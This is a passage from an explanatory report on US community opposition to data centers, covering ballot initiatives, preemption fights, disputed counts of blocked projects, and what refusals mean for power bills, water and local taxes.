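In states that allow citizen initiatives, voters can act without the legislature. An Ohio group proposed a constitutional amendment to ban data centers above 25 megawatts but didn't collect the 413,487 signatures it needed by July 1. It now hopes to get the amendment on the November 2027 ballot.

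A proposed Massachusetts law would require two thirds of local voters to approve a data center before it could get a local permit. The developer would also need a contract that shields other customers from the data center's electricity costs, and proof that the water system could supply it (Ballotpedia News, *Massachusetts initiative would require local voter approval and other conditions*). If most people oppose a data center near them, as polls suggest, few projects would get two thirds of the vote, so the law could work much like a ban. The earliest possible vote on the initiative is in November 2028.

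### Guides from national groups

Residents and local officials can now get help with these tactics from published guides. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, has published a toolkit with sample language for local, state and federal rules. Local Progress, a network of local elected officials, adapted it into a guide for towns with no data center yet, towns whose laws predate hyperscale data centers, and towns that already have a data center and want to limit the harm or stop it from expanding.

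Sample ordinance language can save a small town a lot of money, since a part-time council may have no lawyer who knows the subject. It can also help a campaign move quickly from a complaint to a specific proposal, as Kayleigh Henry's group did in New Jersey. But an ordinance copied from another state may not fit local law, and a developer's lawyers will look for mistakes.

Residents should check a guide's figures before they repeat them at a hearing, because a developer who can show that one number is wrong may persuade officials to ignore the rest. The Local Progress guide says a single data center could use 5 million gallons of water a day, or about 1.8 billion a year. A 100-megawatt data center with evaporative cooling would average closer to 1 million gallons a day, so only a much larger campus would use 5 million every day.

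The guide calls data center construction a "corporate power grab", so a council that wants to approve a data center on good terms may find the Federation of American Scientists' comparison of signed agreements more useful.

### When a state or the federal government overrides a town

Local governments get their powers from the state, so the state can take them back or restrict them. Utah had already taken some back when it created MIDA, the state authority that oversees Stratos, so Box Elder County's new limits on data centers don't apply to that project. Michigan law bars towns from excluding a legitimate land use, and Related Digital used that law against Saline Township.

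Opponents of a local measure can also argue that state law overrides it. Business groups made this argument against Port Washington's ordinance on tax districts, but a judge dismissed their lawsuit in October.

After considering a statewide moratorium, South Dakota's legislature passed SB 135, which prevents the state from limiting local governments' authority to regulate or ban data centers. Unless a later legislature repeals the law, a county can reject a data center without a state agency overruling it.

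The federal government has limited control over local zoning, but it can offer its own land, where local zoning generally doesn't apply. In July 2025 the Department of Energy chose four of its sites for AI data centers. Neighbors of those sites can comment on environmental reviews and object to the power lines, but they can't ask a county board to refuse a rezoning.

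## Whether blocking projects works

*Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports that community opposition stopped 16 data center projects in the United States from July to September 2026, up from seven in the same months of 2025. Refusing a project can protect a town's land and water, but it does much less for power bills because the developer may build elsewhere on the same grid. There is little sign so far that opposition has reduced how much companies build overall.

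### How many projects opponents have stopped

The most widely quoted count comes from Data Center Watch, an initiative of 10a Labs, a company that does research for AI firms. Data Center Watch's *Data center opposition has consolidated* reports that local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, from January to March 2026. It found 833 opposition groups in 49 states, compared with 396 at the end of 2025.

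The table's 2025 project count comes from Fortune (2026), and its second-quarter figures come from TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). The third-quarter count is by Relae, which Johnson's *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (2026) describes as a climate solutions company formerly known as Carbon Direct.

| Period | Who counted | What they counted | Projects | Announced value |
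|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of 2025 | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | At least 48 | At least $156 billion |
| January–March 2026 | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | At least 75 | About $130 billion |
| April–June 2026 | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| July–September 2026 | Relae | Stopped | 16 | $64 billion |

Of the 16 projects Relae counted, local governments formally denied seven, zoning bans ended four, and developers withdrew five. The count leaves out delays, so the low number doesn't mean that opposition faded.

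Data Center Watch says the first quarter of 2026 roughly matched all of 2025. The quarter had over 50% more projects than the previous year, but their total value was about a sixth lower. The average value per project fell from about $3.3 billion to $1.7 billion, so either opponents are taking on smaller projects or the researchers are finding more of the small ones.

A few very large proposals can also change the totals substantially. Data Center Watch counted $98 billion in the second quarter of 2025 alone, from only 20 projects, according to The Decoder's *Local resistance blocks $98 billion in AI data center projects*.

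The number of opposition groups more than doubled in the first quarter of 2026, then rose by only ten in the second, to 843. Better searching may explain some of the first-quarter increase.

### What the dollar totals include

Data Center Watch's headline figures combine blocked and delayed projects, so a project that a lawsuit delays for a few months can add as much to the total as one that is never built. Its first report, in 2025, separately listed $18 billion of projects blocked over two years and $46 billion delayed, which means blocked projects made up only 28% of the value.

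The engineering consultancy Exponent (2025) pointed out other problems with that first report. Permitting and regulatory changes, not activists, had caused many of the delays. Several large projects listed as blocked or canceled had met no local opposition, because the company had withdrawn one proposal and submitted a similar one nearby. Data Center Watch may have improved its methods since then.

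The values are also developers' announced investments rather than actual spending. The campus in Saline Township, Michigan, could add either $4.8 billion or $43 billion to a total, depending on the date of the valuation. When a council refuses a rezoning, the developer has usually not yet bought the servers and can spend most of the money elsewhere.

Data Center Watch sells its detailed findings. It priced one report at $2,500, according to its *Q2 2025 Update*, and charges separately for project-level data. Selling this information gives the company a reason to publish large totals, and the paywall makes the list hard for outsiders to check.

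But a narrower count shows the same trend. Heatmap Pro, a research service, counted at least 25 cancellations caused by local opposition in 2025, up from six in 2024, according to Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026). Fortune reported more than 20 in the first quarter of 2026. Opponents are stopping more projects than they used to, even if the dollar totals exaggerate the increase.

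The share of projects that opponents affect is less clear. The 45 projects that Data Center Watch counted in the second quarter of 2026 equaled more than half the number of large projects it began tracking in that period. Heatmap Pro found opposition to 99 of about 770 planned data centers, or 13%. Data Center Watch looks for political risk, so it probably hears first about projects already in trouble, and Heatmap Pro's lower figure is likely closer to the national share.

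### Delays from power and equipment shortages

Many data centers would open late even if nobody objected to them. Sightline Climate (2026), a research firm, estimated in early 2026 that 30 to 50% of the capacity due worldwide that year was unlikely to open by year-end. About 16 gigawatts was due across roughly 140 projects, but only 5 gigawatts was under construction. The other 11 gigawatts showed no sign of construction, which typically takes 12 to 18 months.

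Sightline blamed the delays on power constraints, equipment shortages and local opposition, but it didn't say how much each contributed. According to Latitude Media (2026), Sightline had recorded only nine outright cancellations, and a quarter of the projects due in 2026 hadn't disclosed where they would get their electricity. Sightline analyst Olivia Wang called community resistance "a true material driver of attrition". One of Sightline's examples was a $1 billion data center in Michigan, reportedly for Meta, whose developers withdrew their rezoning request in December 2025 after months of protest.

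If half of the 16 gigawatts arrived on time, the world would still add 8 gigawatts in 2026, about a third more than the nearly 6 gigawatts it added in 2025. The 2025 total was a record, and Wang expected 2026 to beat it, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). News outlets often shortened the estimate to "half of data centers are delayed", which makes it sound as if construction had collapsed.

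Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, argue that even the original estimate is badly wrong. They say two companies alone had more than 5 gigawatts under construction in the United States, and that Sightline counted speculative projects that no careful forecaster expected in 2026. Their own forecast of how much capacity the largest technology companies would build for themselves in North America by the end of the year had changed by only about 1% in six months. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, has a commercial reason to attack this forecast because it sells a rival one, but satellite images of construction sites are better evidence than press releases.

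*Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026) describes a July report by another firm, Currence, that gives the same range of 30 to 50%, 777 tracked projects and 5 gigawatts under construction as Sightline's report. The two reports should therefore count as one estimate. That estimate was probably out of date by July, since some construction must have started or finished since Sightline's report.

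### The effect on the total amount built

The 25 projects canceled in 2025 would have drawn at least 4.7 gigawatts. The consulting firm Wood Mackenzie put all disclosed US data center plans at 241 gigawatts at the end of that year, a third of it under active development, according to the American Public Power Association (2026). The cancellations equaled about 2% of the disclosed total, or 6% of what companies were actively developing.

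US data center investment has also kept growing, reaching $49.3 billion in the second quarter of 2026, 22% more than a year earlier, according to Industrial Info Resources (2026). The firm values the data centers due to start construction between 2026 and 2028 at $2.48 trillion. Relae's quarterly figure of $64 billion is less than 3% of that total, though a year at the same rate would come to about 10%.

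Knuhtsen and colleagues think opposition matters little to the national total because it mostly stops projects that are only proposals, with no equipment on order and no agreement to connect to the grid. Four Indiana counties that had adopted moratoriums, for example, had no data centers. Many governments have since acted before any developer applied. Data Center Watch (2026), in *Briefing 09/24/2026*, lists Santa Fe County, New Mexico, which paused construction for 18 months, and Independence County, Arkansas, which paused it through 2031.

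This is a good explanation of why opposition hasn't reduced construction in 2026, but a weaker guide to later years. SemiAnalysis says a data center can take more than four years to open after the land is bought. Most of those opening now got their land and permits before the protests spread, while many projects that towns refused in 2026 wouldn't have opened until 2028 or later. Some projects that exist only on paper today will also eventually be built.

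### What became of the blocked projects

Some developers have dropped their projects. In July 2026, QTS abandoned a 2,100-acre plan near Manassas National Battlefield Park in Virginia after local protests and legal challenges, according to S&P Global (2026). The plan had been in development for years, which suggests that opponents can sometimes defeat an experienced developer late in the process. In Wake County, North Carolina, the developer Natelli withdrew a 250-megawatt project and blamed zoning changes, Fortune (2026) reported.

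In Matthews, a suburb of Charlotte, developers pulled a project from the council's October 2025 agenda after Mayor John Higdon told them it faced unanimous defeat. The project would have funded half the city's budget. Higdon told Fortune (2026) that messages from the public ran "999 to one against".

Other projects moved to new sites. Tract, a company that prepares land for data centers, proposed a $14 billion campus called Project Range west of Phoenix. The cities of Goodyear and Buckeye objected that the land was zoned for homes, and Tract withdrew its applications in the spring of 2024, according to The Real Deal (2024). Later that year Tract announced a 1.8-gigawatt campus on another site in Buckeye, and its chief executive thanked the mayor and city council for their help, Data Center Dynamics reported. The new site covers about 2,000 acres and could hold up to 40 data centers.

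Buckeye's objection did move the planned campus off land meant for housing. But counting Project Range as $14 billion of blocked investment would be misleading for the region as a whole. Baxtel's *Tract*, an industry directory entry, lists the second site as still in planning, so even with Tract's return, it isn't yet certain that anyone will build there.

The Project Blue data center went ahead on its original site, just outside Tucson, even after the city council voted against annexing the land. But the developer switched to air cooling, which made the project much less of a threat to the water supply.

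Some developers shrank their projects, as O'Leary did with Stratos in Utah. In Arizona, Vermaland cut the number of data center buildings in its La Osa project by 80% and offered to limit its demand to 1 gigawatt, according to the Washington Examiner's *Data center developer cuts 80% of massive Arizona project after backlash*. The original plan included up to 3 gigawatts of its own power supply. If planned demand was also 3 gigawatts, the limit would reduce it by about two thirds.

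A smaller project may not satisfy opponents. In East Whiteland, Pennsylvania, developers dropped a proposal to enlarge an approved data center by roughly 60% and offered landscaping, sound barriers and lower water use. The developers concluded that residents saw the choice as "data center vs. no data center". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that residents called the smaller plan a win but kept suing, arguing that the project's 2018 approvals had expired.

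Developers have also reversed refusals by suing. Saline Township settled within weeks, and construction went ahead. Hill County, Texas, rescinded a one-year ban after a developer sued, according to TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed*. A count of opponents' victories that included the ban would need correcting.

Opponents can also delay a well-funded project for a long time without blocking it. Oracle and the developer STACK planned a campus in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, that would generate its own power from gas. State regulators received about 7,155 comments and postponed their decision on its air permits. The state land office refused to let the gas pipeline cross public land. Environmental groups joined the federal pipeline case, where the regulator's staff had already objected to missing paperwork.

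Oracle told investors in June 2026 that it would deliver the campus to its customer in the first half of 2027. Knuhtsen and colleagues now expect first power in 2029. Oracle also replaced the planned gas turbines with fuel cells, which would cut the requested limit on nitrogen oxide pollution from about 500 tons a year to about 37. Residents probably couldn't have caused the delay alone, since the project also needed a pipeline that hadn't been built.

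### What a refusal does for bills, water and taxes

If a developer moves a project to the next county in the PJM region, the town that refused it may still pay the same higher capacity price but collect none of the project's tax revenue. Moving the project to Texas would help PJM's customers, but it would add to demand on the Texas grid.

Even cancelling a project may not lower bills soon. If opponents had stopped a 1.4-gigawatt campus before PJM's July 2026 auction, and the local utility had removed it from the demand forecast in time, PJM's shortfall would have shrunk from 6,831 megawatts to a little more than 5,000, and the price would probably have stayed at the $325 cap. The grid would have been slightly more reliable, but households would have saved nothing on their capacity charges. Cancellations could save customers more if the cap expires as planned, or if enough of them happen before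 the same auction.

Refusing a project does more to hold down bills where a small cooperative or city-owned utility would have had to serve it. The utility avoids the cost of new local equipment and the risk of shifting the data center's costs to other customers.

The effect on water is more local. A town that blocks a project keeps its water if the new site draws on a different river or aquifer, but if the site draws on the same one, the town may have given up its chance to set conditions. Superior, Wisconsin, adopted a one-year moratorium in June 2026 after Google proposed a $2 billion data center in neighboring Hermantown, Minnesota. Superior can keep data centers off its land, but it can't set conditions in Hermantown or tax what Google builds there.

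Losing the tax revenue matters more in some places than others. Prince William County, where QTS abandoned a site, already collects hundreds of millions of dollars a year from data centers. Matthews gave up a project worth half its budget and has no comparable income. Giving it up can still be a reasonable choice if residents value what they kept more than lower taxes or better services.

### How developers and investors have responded

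Knuhtsen and colleagues report that developers increasingly withdraw before a vote so that opponents elsewhere can't point to a public rejection. The developers then look for a friendlier county, submit a modified design, or choose former industrial or unincorporated land that needs fewer approvals. Tract's second site allows data centers without a rezoning. Tract paid more than $136 million for land that the seller had bought for $40 million in 2022, though land prices near Phoenix depend on much besides zoning.

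Developers can also pay a company called Milldam to find out where residents are likely to oppose a data center. Milldam scans social media, studies reactions to earlier projects and talks to local utilities and chambers of commerce, according to Bisnow's *'Playing Catch-Up'*. This could prevent some hopeless fights, but it could also steer data centers toward places where residents are less organized, even if those places have less water or weaker power lines.

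There is less evidence that investors are pulling out. The Decoder reported in 2025 that some real estate firms were considering selling land because they worried they wouldn't get approval. Total investment has grown since then, so any pullback has been too small to show up in the national figures.

Announced data center projects increasingly include on-site power, partly because of opposition. Projects that would generate some or all of their own power make up fewer than 10% of those Currence tracks but nearly half of the planned capacity. Semafor's *Data centers hit by power delays, equipment shortages* (2026) attributes the shift to on-site power mainly to the long wait for grid power. Sightline found that only 3% of the data centers due in 2026 would rely solely on on-site power.

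Opposition has had a clearer effect on the terms developers offer. Vermaland promised on-site power and low water use to ease residents' concerns, and the largest technology companies agreed to more public scrutiny in 2026 after years of asking officials to sign nondisclosure agreements. A town willing to reject a project can use that leverage to get a written water limit or payment guarantee. It loses some of that leverage if the developer decides that no offer would be good enough, as happened in East Whiteland.
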